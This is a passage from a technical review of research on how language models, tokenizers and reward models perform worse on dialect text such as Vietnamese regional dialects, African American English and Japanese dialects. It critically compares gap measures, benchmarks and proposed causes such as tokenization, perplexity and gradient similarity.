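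Human rewriting is expensive, though, and each item reflects one person's usage. Rewriting can also change the meaning. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked each of 2,400 rewrites and found that 72.1% kept the meaning fully, 21.4% partly and 6.5% not at all. If the faulty rewrites stayed in the test, some of the accuracy loss it measures comes from changed meaning rather than dialect.

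For EnDive, GPT-4o was given three examples of each dialect and translated questions from 12 tests into five varieties of English. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 translations, and the average was at least 6.0 out of 7 for every dialect and criterion. Some translations still changed the question. One item gives "He don't work on Mondays, right?" as the dialect form of "Does he work on Mondays?", with "no" as the correct answer to both. But if he has Mondays off, the natural answer to the dialect question is "yes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3 answered "yes", which Gupta and colleagues present as a misunderstanding of dialect.

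### Reporting the gap

The simplest measure of the dialect gap is the difference between the standard and dialect scores in percentage points. Faisal and colleagues prefer a relative gap, $G$, which divides that difference by the standard score, as Zhou and colleagues did for image and video generators.

*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of the two scores, $S_{\text{dialect}}/S_{\text{standard}}$, which equals $1-G$. A ratio of 1 means no loss.

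In EnDive, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92.06% of the questions correctly in standard American English and 88.89% in African American English (AAE). The loss is 3.17 percentage points, but it looks more serious when expressed as a 40% increase in the error rate.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 92.06 − 88.89 | 3.2 points |
| Relative gap | 3.17 / 92.06 | 3.4% |
| Ratio | 88.89 / 92.06 | 0.966 |
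| Growth in wrong answers | 11.11 / 7.94 − 1 | 40% |

A user who writes in AAE gets 40% more wrong answers from this model, although its relative gap is only 3.4%. The relative gap is also unstable when the standard score is very low, because it is calculated by dividing by that score. In DIALECTBENCH's name-recognition task, the fine-tuned models' gap for Sorbian, a pair of Slavic languages in eastern Germany, was −1,163%, meaning the other variety scored more than 12 times as high as the one chosen as the baseline. This one result pulled the task's average gap down to −28.6%, which makes it look as if models generally do better on non-standard varieties.

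Averages also hide answers that change in both directions. Let $b$ be the share of items that a model gets right in the standard variety and wrong in dialect, and let $c$ be the share that it gets wrong in the standard variety and right in dialect. The items that it gets right or wrong in both versions cancel out, so

$$S_{\text{standard}} - S_{\text{dialect}} = b - c$$

Tran and colleagues call $b$ the harmful-flip rate. Another measure, $b / S_{\text{standard}}$, is the share of questions answered correctly in the standard variety that the model gets wrong in dialect. It ignores $c$, so it rises when a model's answers change with the wording, even if the model does equally well on both versions.

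The widely quoted figure of "up to a 20% reduction" in accuracy comes from *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), and it counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Pan, Choi and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite about 35,000 questions in six varieties of English. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). The table shows the losses in percentage points for Singaporean English, which usually had the largest losses.

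| Model and test | Loss over all rewritten questions | Loss among questions answered correctly in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MMLU | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, BoolQ | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 2.8 | 11.2 |

Gemma 2B lost more than a fifth of its correct answers on MMLU and gained as many from questions it had got wrong. It answered 34% of the standard questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Over all questions, the largest loss in accuracy for any combination of dialect, model and test was 5.6 percentage points.

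None of these measures captures prejudice against dialect speakers. A model could lose no accuracy on dialect text and still judge people unfavourably for writing in it. Gupta and colleagues cite studies that found such prejudice in models' judgements about employability, criminality and medical diagnoses.

### Six Vietnamese dialect groups

Tran and colleagues built VialectBench, the most detailed recent test outside English, from 400 items in standard Vietnamese. The items cover four tasks: naming the emotion in a social media post, deciding whether one statement follows from another, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and answering multiple-choice questions about school literature. People from six dialect regions rewrote every item in their own dialect, producing 2,400 versions. They changed only the post, statement, question or answer options, and left the passages in standard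 Vietnamese.

The team tested GPT-4o and nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The average loss on dialect text was 2.82 percentage points. The paper gives this as a percentage, but its table of gaps subtracts the dialect score from the standard one, and the table's six regional averages have a mean of 2.83. The ten models averaged 62.2% on standard Vietnamese, so the relative loss was about 4.5%.

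The team also measured how unexpected the dialect text was to a language model, using perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, this is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The table gives the dialect version's perplexity divided by that of the matching standard version, averaged over all pairs.

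| Dialect group | Perplexity ratio | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.42 (a gain) |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| Thanh Hoa (north-central) | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan (south-central) | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh (north-central) | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| Quang Binh to Hue (north-central) | 3.33 | 6.17 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99 across the six groups. Northern Vietnamese is the closest to the written standard, and the northern rewrites were slightly more predictable to the model than the originals. The dialects of the north-central coast were the least predictable and had the largest drop in accuracy. Six groups is a small sample, however, and Tran and colleagues caution that the ranking may depend on the model used to measure perplexity, a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

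Perplexity did not predict which tasks would lose the most accuracy. The multiple-choice items had the lowest perplexity ratio, 1.44, but the second-largest loss, 2.55 points. Deciding whether a statement follows from another had a ratio of 2.24 and the smallest loss, 1.45 points. Accuracy fell most on answering questions about a passage, by 5.21 points on average and by 9.76 in the dialects from Quang Binh to Hue. In that task a model has to match a question in dialect with a passage in standard Vietnamese, which may contain the answer but not the regional word used in the question.

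GPT-4o had the highest scores on standard Vietnamese and lost the least on dialect text, about 1.0 point on average. Its largest loss was 2.0 points, on the southern dialect. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters lost 10.4 points on the dialects from Quang Binh to Hue.

A loss of 1 point is hard to tell from chance on a test of this size. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the gap is approximately

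$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

GPT-4o scored lower on all six dialect groups than on standard Vietnamese, but the size of its loss on any single group is uncertain. If a model changed 4% of its 400 answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, its accuracy would fall by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

A small gap can also come from a weak model. Vistral 7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, lost only 1.5 points on average, but it got just 19% of the inference items right in standard Vietnamese. The smallest Qwen model scored exactly 33% on those items in every version, which is the score it would get by always giving the same answer if that answer were correct for a third of the items.

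Across the four central groups, harmful flips affected 6.54% of items on average, while the average score fell by 3.9 points. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the team scored answers about passages by how many words they shared with the correct answer but counted flips by exact match. Still, the gap between them suggests that dialect improved some answers, though it worsened more.

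### Reasoning in African American English

The problems in ReDial take several steps of reasoning and cover programming, mathematics, logic, and planning. In the planning problems, a model works out how quickly someone can finish a set of jobs when some can be done at the same time. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models solved when Lin and colleagues tested them in late 2024 without telling them to reason step by step.

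| Model | Standard English | AAE | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 |

Average accuracy across all 13 models fell from 59.7% on standard English to 52.9% on dialect text, a relative drop of 11%. Only Llama 3 8B's loss could easily be due to chance. It solved just 2.5% of the planning problems in standard English, so its accuracy on them had little room to fall.

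Most of GPT-4o's loss came from planning problems. It solved 78.3% of the 240 planning problems in standard English and 31.2% in AAE, which accounts for about 9.3 of the 11.6 points it lost overall. On the other three kinds of problem it lost between 0.3 and 5 points. When asked to think step by step, it lost 10 points on planning and about 4 overall. The same instruction raised GPT-4's overall loss from 6.7 to 11.5 points, so it doesn't reliably help.

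Lin and colleagues also tested whether models do worse on AAE simply because it is unfamiliar to them. For the three models they measured, the AAE problems had about twice the perplexity of the standard ones. They then added typing errors to the standard problems until their perplexity was at least as high as that of the AAE versions. The larger models still did worse on the AAE problems than on misspelled standard problems with similar perplexity. So perplexity, which closely tracked the losses across the Vietnamese dialects, cannot fully explain the losses on AAE.

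Some errors came from misread instructions. GPT-4o took a sentence beginning "you gon' write a python function" as a general remark and did not use the function name that followed. Programming tests usually call a function by name, so a correct program with the wrong name fails. Other errors involved double negatives and comparisons of quantities.

### Five dialects of English, and three rules of grammar

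EnDive extends the comparison to Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English as well as AAE. The average loss across seven models was 4.2 points in AAE, 5.9 in Indian English and about 5.2 in each of the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.5 to 3.6 points depending on the dialect, and o1 lost 3.7 to 4.9. GPT-4o mini had the largest single loss, 12.4 points in Indian English.

These losses are probably larger than users would see in practice, because Gupta and colleagues discarded rewrites that were nearly identical to the original. The model ranking also looks odd. Llama 3 8B scored 82.7% on the AAE questions, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 79.8%, so small differences between models on this benchmark deserve little weight.

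Pan and colleagues looked for the features of grammar that do the damage. They singled out three rules, each of which occurs in several dialects:

| Rule | Standard English | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" | is there a difference between … | is it a difference between … |
| No form of "be" before a noun | Alpha emission is a type of what? | Alpha emission a type of what? |
| "Y'all" for "you" | can you drive … | can y'all drive … |

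Each of the three dialect rules, applied alone, reproduced 64 to 85% of the loss from the full set of rules in the Appalachian, African American and Southern varieties that use it. These percentages cover only questions to which the rule applies and which the model had answered correctly in standard English, so the three rules explain less of the overall loss than the percentages suggest. Replacing "there" with "it" lowered accuracy by 3.1 points where the rule applied, but that was only 1,629 of the roughly 35,000 questions. When each rule is weighted by how often it applies, the three together lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points over all questions, compared with an average loss of about 1.4 points in African American English.

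The effects of dialect rules also do not add up. On 4,452 questions to which three common rules of Singaporean English all applied, the losses from each rule alone summed to 1.2 points, but applying all three at once lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Among the questions that models had answered correctly in standard English, applying two of these rules together lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate losses. Testing rules one at a time is therefore a poor way to estimate how much accuracy models lose on a whole dialect.

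The study does not compare dialect text with ordinary rewording in standard English, which would also change some answers. But Multi-VALUE leaves out much of what makes human AAE hard for models, as the experiments with ReDial show, so Pan and colleagues think the losses they measured may be underestimates.

### Japanese dialects, in text and speech

Mizumoto and colleagues tested language models on a different task, translating 20 Japanese dialects into English. A chatbot can often give a plausible reply without interpreting every word correctly. If someone uses a dialect word for a food they ate today, "Was it good?" is a plausible reply whatever the food was, but a correct translation has to name the food. In the Tsugaru dialect, for example, *taigi* means "annoying", which is *mendokusai* in standard Japanese.

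The team tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three of them designed for Japanese, on sentences that speakers had put into their own dialects. They scored each translation with both BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation, and BLEURT, a trained model that estimates how close the two are in meaning. The table shows the ratio of dialect to standard scores as a range across the four models and two halves of the data.

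| Input | Ratio by BLEU | Ratio by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Speech | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.88 to 0.93 |

For text, the loss is 14 to 27% by BLEU but 4 to 10% by BLEURT on the same output. BLEU penalises a translation that uses different words for the same meaning. GPT-4o wrote the reference translations from the standard Japanese sentences, which may also favour translations of the standard version. A relative loss in either score is therefore not comparable with a loss of correct answers in the other tests.

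The loss was larger for speech than for text in most cases, but a computer voice read the standard sentences while people spoke the dialect ones, so the comparison also reflects the difference between synthetic and human speech. The dialects that text models handled badly were mostly the same ones that speech models handled badly, with a correlation of 0.85 by BLEU. Tsugaru and Akita, both in the far north of Japan's main island, were among the hardest dialects even as text.

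### Why the estimates differ

GPT-4o appears in several of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | Who wrote the dialect | GPT-4o's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VialectBench, six Vietnamese groups | people | 1.0 on average |
| EnDive, five dialects of English | GPT-4o | 4.0 to 7.0 |
| ReDial, AAE | people | 11.6, or about 4 with step-by-step reasoning |

For most questions in VialectBench, the model chooses from a few possible answers or finds the answer in a passage. The problems in ReDial require many successive steps, and misreading a phrase in a planning problem can make all the later steps wrong. Models lose much less accuracy when easy questions are reworded in dialect. In Pan and colleagues' tests, models answered 94 to 98% of the SciQ questions correctly in standard English and lost at most 2.6 points in any dialect.

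The measured loss also depends on which items a test includes. Tran and colleagues used a list of dialect words to pick items that were likely to change in dialect, and EnDive keeps only rewrites that differ substantially from the original. Both choices make a test more sensitive, but they also make its average loss larger than in everyday use, where many messages contain few or no dialect features. The figure a study highlights may also be an extreme. *Trans-EnV* reports accuracy losses of up to 46.3%, but the researchers used language models to rewrite six tests in 38 varieties of English and evaluated seven models. That makes up to 1,596 combinations, so the largest loss is a poor guide to the typical one.

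Larger models usually lose less accuracy. Among the Qwen models on VialectBench, the average loss was 4.5 points with 0.5 billion parameters, 4.4 with 3 billion and 2.7 with 7 billion. But on ReDial, Llama 3 lost 6.6 points with 70 billion parameters and 0.9 with 8 billion, because the smaller model failed many of the problems in both standard English and dialect, which left fewer that it could fail only in dialect.

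### The newest models

Few researchers have tested models from 2026 on dialect. The newest model with a result in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used a revised version of ReDial to test GPT-5.5, a smaller version of GPT-5.5, and six models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Accuracy was lower on AAE in every family and at every size. With about 300 questions per condition, a test like this can detect large losses but can't reliably detect losses of 1 or 2 points. For example, if 4% of answers changed from right to wrong and 2% changed from wrong to right, the gap would be 2 points with a standard error of 1.4.

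Dialect can also make language models worse at carrying out tasks as agents. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that rewriting requests in dialect lowered the scores of email agents on all three benchmarks. The loss remained even when an agent had already retrieved the right emails, so better search alone would not remove it. The rewrites applied every dialect rule wherever it fitted, as a deliberate worst case. The model with the highest score on ordinary requests was also the one whose results changed significantly in the most conditions, so the strongest models of late 2026 may still do worse on dialect.

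## At which stage of building a language model does the loss arise?

Developers build a language model by choosing a tokenizer, pretraining the model, and then adjusting it in post-training, which includes fine-tuning, to give the kind of answers people prefer. The loss in performance on dialect text can arise at any of these stages or when people use the finished model. Knowing where it begins would help developers choose a remedy, since a better tokenizer can't make up for dialect text that the model wasn't trained on.

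Yang made the broadest attempt to follow dialect through all these stages. *The Dialect Tax* compares pairs of English texts that differ in variety but not in meaning. The pairs are reasoning problems from ReDial in standard English and African American English (AAE), AAE tweets that people rewrote in standard English, and sentences that the rule-based program Multi-VALUE converted into five varieties. To check that the pairs matched in meaning, Yang ran the tweets and the Multi-VALUE sentences through an embedding model. The tweet pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and the Multi-VALUE pairs scored above 0.98, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

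Yang presents good evidence of a gap at every stage but weak evidence for the conclusion that the "dialect tax" accumulates from one stage to the next. Yang trained no models, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so the study can't distinguish gaps created at a stage from gaps inherited from earlier ones. The measurements are also in different units, from tokens per word to points of accuracy, so they can't be added up.

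### How a tokenizer splits dialect words

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. It breaks the text into bytes, which for English are single letters and punctuation marks. It then joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece wherever that pair occurs, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "doing" 90 times, "doin" 10 times, and 500 other words that end in "-ing" but begin in many different ways. The first four merges would be:

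| Merge | Times the pair occurs | "doing" becomes | "doin" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | d, o, i, n, g | d, o, i, n |
| i + n | 600 | d, o, in, g | d, o, in |
| in + g | 590 | d, o, ing | d, o, in |
| d + o | 100 | do, ing | do, in |
| do + ing | 90 | doing | do, in |

The program splits every later text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "doin" always reaches the model as two pieces unless the vocabulary is large enough to include a pair that occurred only ten times.

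Most tokenizers also cut text into word-like chunks before any merging, and merges can't cross the cuts. If this step separates digits from letters, "2day" stays in at least two pieces however often people write it. Wegmann and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by pretraining a separate BERT model, with 110 million parameters, for each tokenizer. How the text was cut affected the results more than the vocabulary size or the sample text did. The best settings differed between tasks where spelling and dialect should not affect the answer, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and tasks where they should, such as deciding whether one person wrote two texts.

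### How many extra tokens dialect text needs

Yang counted tokens with seven tokenizers, ranging from those of GPT-2 and BERT to that of GPT-5. The AAE tweets needed about seven more tokens per hundred words than their standard versions. Newer tokenizers showed no statistically reliable improvement.

Yang compared the total number of tokens in the Multi-VALUE sentences. The AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English texts had more tokens than the standard English text, while the Indian and Singaporean English texts had fewer, probably because the rules for those two varieties leave out words such as articles. The table shows this comparison alongside each variety's perplexity, as a multiple of the perplexity of the matching standard text.

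| Variety | Tokens, compared with standard English | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | more | 2.10 |
| AAE | more | 3.13 |
| Chicano English | more | 1.46 |
| Indian English | fewer | 3.99 |
| Singaporean English | fewer | 4.92 |

Extra tokens do not seem to be the main reason for the loss. If they were, models should do best on Indian and Singaporean English, but these are the least predictable of the five varieties. Indian English also had the largest average loss of accuracy in EnDive, the benchmark that GPT-4o helped to write.

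Yang also observes that the order of the dialects by token count loosely follows the incomes of their speakers in the United States. The two varieties with the fewest tokens have the highest incomes, which would happen by chance one time in ten. The income figure for Indian English describes Indian immigrants in the United States, but most speakers of Indian English live in India.

British English also needs more tokens than American English. In *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 1,813 pairs of American and British forms through nine tokenizers. GPT-4o's tokenizer used an average of 2.65 tokens for an American spelling and 2.77 for the British one, a gap of 4.5%. Where the two varieties use different words, such as "vacation" and "holiday", the gap was 16%. Across all nine tokenizers, this vocabulary gap ranged from 13 to 19%. Only the tokenizer of Velvet, an Italian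 model, used slightly fewer tokens for British spellings than for American ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

Some of the gap in spelling may come from length. "Colour", "jewellery" and "programme" have more letters than "color", "jewelry" and "program", so a tokenizer might split the British forms more often even if it were built from equal amounts of both varieties. Any remaining bias spreads when developers reuse tokenizers. StableLM comes from a British company, but its scores match those of GPT-4's tokenizer, and Nayeem and Rafiei think its developers probably adopted that tokenizer.

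### What happens when models read letter by letter

To find out how much of the AAE gap comes from subword splitting, Yang gave nine models text split into single characters. Tokenizer vocabularies include single characters, so a program can spell out "building" letter by letter without changing the model. Standard and dialect forms are then split in the same way. If subword splitting caused the accuracy gap on ReDial, the gap should shrink.

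It did not shrink consistently. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, and statistical tests found no overall change.

Yang's account of input entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads, is inconsistent. The introduction states that character input narrows the gap in input entropy between dialect and standard text, but the results section reports changes that vary by model and concludes that the gap does not narrow. The results section is the better guide because it gives the numbers. AAE had higher input entropy than standard English in 93.0% of pairs with either kind of input.

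Yang also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two varieties using a model's internal state just before it answered. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time with ordinary tokens and 86 to 99.6% of the time with characters. Information about dialect therefore survives without subword splitting, but it isn't necessarily harmful, because a model needs it to reply in the user's dialect.

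Character input itself lowers performance, which makes the accuracy result harder to interpret. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Broken Tokens?* and tested it on 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 kept 90.8% of its performance, Llama 3.1 kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 kept 62.0%. They also found evidence that models process such text as if it contained misspellings. Yang compared the gap between dialects rather than the scores themselves, which removes damage that affects both versions equally, but uneven damage could hide a small benefit.

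The test's larger limit is that it changes only how text is fed to a finished model, whose parameters still come from pretraining with the ordinary tokenizer. If splitting "doin" made it harder to learn, the harm would already be in the parameters, and spelling the word out later could not undo it.

How a tokenizer splits text can affect what a model learns. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) relied on the fact that a tokenizer adds pieces to its vocabulary in a fixed order and stops at an arbitrary size. The last pieces added resemble the first ones left out, so a jump in how well the model predicts them must come from the tokenizer. In models with 850 million parameters, a string of characters was about 2.7 times as probable when it had its own token as when the tokenizer split it in two. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, it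 was up to about 17 times as probable.

The result is a reason not to dismiss the tokenizer, although these models are small and a lower probability for a word doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer about it. Yang's experiment suggests that splitting words at inference isn't the main cause of the accuracy gap, but it provides little evidence about splitting during pretraining.

### How much less predictable AAE is after pretraining

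A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Yang measured the loss of nine pretrained models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on both versions of the ReDial problems. The average loss per token was 0.56 nats higher on AAE. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the ratio of the two perplexities is

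$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{AAE}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{standard}}} = e^{0.56} \approx 1.75$$

For individual models the gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, or ratios of about 1.6 to 1.9. Yang also gives a median ratio of 1.65 for a wider set of models that includes post-trained versions. The median ratio for the tweets is higher, at 2.89.

Too little African American English (AAE) in the training text would produce such a gap, and documents labelled as AAE make up less than 0.2% of the public corpora that Deas and colleagues counted. But the gap doesn't prove that explanation. A test would have to vary the amount of AAE in the training text and keep everything else the same.

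### Is dialect text harder to learn from?

Yang's most striking result concerns what a model would learn from a text. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number for each parameter that shows how the loss would change if that parameter changed. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a text $x$ and parameters $\theta$, the gradient is

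$$g(x;\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x;\theta)$$

If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on text $A$, its loss on text $B$ changes by approximately

$$\ell(B;\,\theta - \eta\, g_A) - \ell(B;\,\theta) \approx -\eta\, \lVert g_A \rVert\, \lVert g_B \rVert \cos(g_A, g_B)$$

A high cosine similarity between two gradients therefore means that training on one text also helps with the other. Zero means it makes no difference, and a negative value means it does harm. Yang took this test from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026). The gradient of a model with billions of parameters is too large to store for every text, so Yang compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the similarities.

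If a model learned only from meaning, the dialect and standard English versions of a problem should have very similar gradients. Their average similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Yang concluded that dialect content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. The table shows the similarity for several ways of altering the standard text, and the ratio of the altered text's perplexity to the original's. The perplexity figures come from the wider set of models.

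| Compared with a standard ReDial problem | Gradient similarity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated standard problem | 0.57 | |
| The same problem, 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| The same problem, 5% extra characters inserted | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| The same problem in random capitals | 0.34 | 1.41 |
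| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Dropping 15% of the characters had almost the same effect on the gradient as rewriting the problem in AAE. Alternating capitals lowered the gradient similarity further, even though it made the text slightly more predictable per token. The test responds strongly to surface form, and a low similarity doesn't show that a text is hard to predict or to learn from.

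The baseline of 0.57 is also high for a reason that has nothing to do with dialect. Unrelated ReDial problems come from the same benchmark and share its style, and many share instructions and a type of task. Kazdan and colleagues describe a gradient as a sum of three parts:

$$g(x;\theta) = \mu(\theta) + \delta_z(\theta) + \xi_x(\theta)$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all texts, $\delta_z$ depends on the meaning $z$, and $\xi_x$ depends on the surface form. Two standard problems share $\mu$ and, because of their common style, probably much of $\xi_x$. The two versions of one problem share $\mu$ and $\delta_z$. The lower similarity between these two versions shows that surface form affects the gradients more than meaning does, which is a weaker claim than Yang's. A fairer baseline would pair the AAE version of one problem with the standard version of another. If that similarity were 0.25, for example,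 shared meaning would add 0.10 across the two dialects.

The pattern may also fade in stronger models. Kazdan and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 educational web texts that they had translated, misspelled or put in odd capitals. In weaker models, some altered texts were only as similar to their originals as unrelated texts were, or even less similar. In more capable models, the altered texts were consistently closer to their originals. Kazdan and colleagues treat high similarity as a sign that a text duplicates another and adds little to training. By that reasoning, a similarity of 0.35 means that a model that has already learned from the standard version of a text can still learn from the AAE version.

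The gradient test also doesn't predict which problems a model gets wrong. Over 10,800 cases, the correlation between a pair's gradient similarity and whether the model answered both versions correctly was −0.013. Yang takes this as evidence that the gradient divergence isn't confined to difficult problems. It also means that the divergence explains very little of the accuracy gap.

### Do token counts or predictability track accuracy?

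Researchers have also compared token counts and predictability directly, as possible explanations for poor results. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, used two measures that other researchers had proposed. Tokenization parity divides the number of tokens in a text by the number in its English version. Information parity divides the total loss on the English version by the total loss on the text:

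$$\text{TP} = \frac{\text{tokens in the text}}{\text{tokens in the English version}}, \qquad \text{IP} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{English version})}{-\ln p(\text{text})}$$

The same formulas can compare a dialect with its standard variety. Suppose a standard text has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, and its dialect version has 107 tokens with an average loss of 2.56. Tokenization parity is 1.07. The total losses are 200 and 274 nats, so information parity is 0.73. Most of the extra loss comes from the dialect tokens being less predictable, and only a little from there being more of them.

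Kanjirangat and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three tasks and correlated their scores with tokenization parity and information parity. Information parity doesn't apply to mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, because mBERT doesn't predict text from left to right. The correlations with tokenization parity should be negative if extra tokens do harm, and the correlations with information parity should be positive if predictability helps.

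| Task | Model | Correlation with tokenization parity | Correlation with information parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a text's topic | Phi-3.5 | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.72 | 0.69 |
| | mBERT | −0.61 | |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Phi-3.5 | −0.83 | 0.62 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.53 | 0.10 |
| | mBERT | −0.94 | |
| Identifying the dialect | Phi-3.5 | 0.64 | −0.41 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.38 | 0.27 |
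| | mBERT | 0.48 | |

Kanjirangat and colleagues concluded that token counts matter most when a model has to pick out an exact stretch of text, and that predictability matters more when the task depends on meaning. The two models that were best at identifying dialects scored higher where texts needed more tokens. The researchers suggest that the fragments of unusual spellings may be clues to the dialect.

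However, most of this evidence is about separate languages. The parity scores cover 54 languages and varieties, including only one form of Arabic, so they can't explain a difference between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. On the passage task, mBERT scored between 0.765 and 0.778 on all seven Arabic dialects but about 0.1 on Korean, and this gap probably accounts for much of the −0.94. The dialect identification results come from only five datasets.

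Even in comparisons across languages, it is unclear whether tokenization causes the loss. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of ten models and five school subjects. But languages with little training text also need more tokens per word, so the lower accuracy could come from the lack of training text instead, and the same confound applies to dialects.

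### Reward models and post-training

The clearest evidence of bias in post-training comes from Mire and colleagues, who tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in AAE. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

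Some of the errors concern safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as 1234.

Reward models consistently scored AAE lower than mainstream English only when rules generated the AAE. On those texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher by a moderate or large margin. On 2,365 pairs that involved AAE written by people, mostly tweets, six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The tweets had no prompts and look little like chatbot answers, which may explain why the results differ. The rules may also be at fault, since one program respells words to match AAE pronunciation, and people who checked its output rated it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

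Yang tested ten reward models in a different way, by keeping the answer the same and changing only the dialect of the question. For a correct answer $y$, the gap is

$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{standard}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

A positive gap means a higher score after the standard question. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was +0.43 for programming, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The mathematics figure could be due to chance, and all the differences were small relative to the spread of the scores. The sign of the gap also depended on the model. A reward model built on the pretrained version of Llama 8B gave scores 0.41 higher after standard questions, while one built on the instruction-tuned version gave scores 0.19 higher after AAE questions.

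The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Post-training mostly compares answers to the same question. If an AAE question lowers the score of every answer by the same amount $c$, then

$$r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_1) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_2) = r(x_{\text{standard}}, y_1) - r(x_{\text{standard}}, y_2)$$

because $c$ cancels out. The better answer still wins, and the chatbot learns much the same lesson. The errors that Mire and colleagues found matter more for training, because there the reward model prefers the wrong answer. Their finding that all 17 models favoured mainstream replies to AAE prompts matters for the same reason, since it gives the chatbot a reason to avoid the user's dialect.

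Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This doesn't show a preference for dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety.

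### What AAE costs in use

Users notice the loss at the last stage. On ReDial, AAE lowered accuracy by an average of 3.09 percentage points across nine post-trained models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Character noise and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. In a separate comparison of eight models that reasoned step by step, the loss on AAE ranged from 1.5 points for Qwen 3 8B to 5.7 for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0%.

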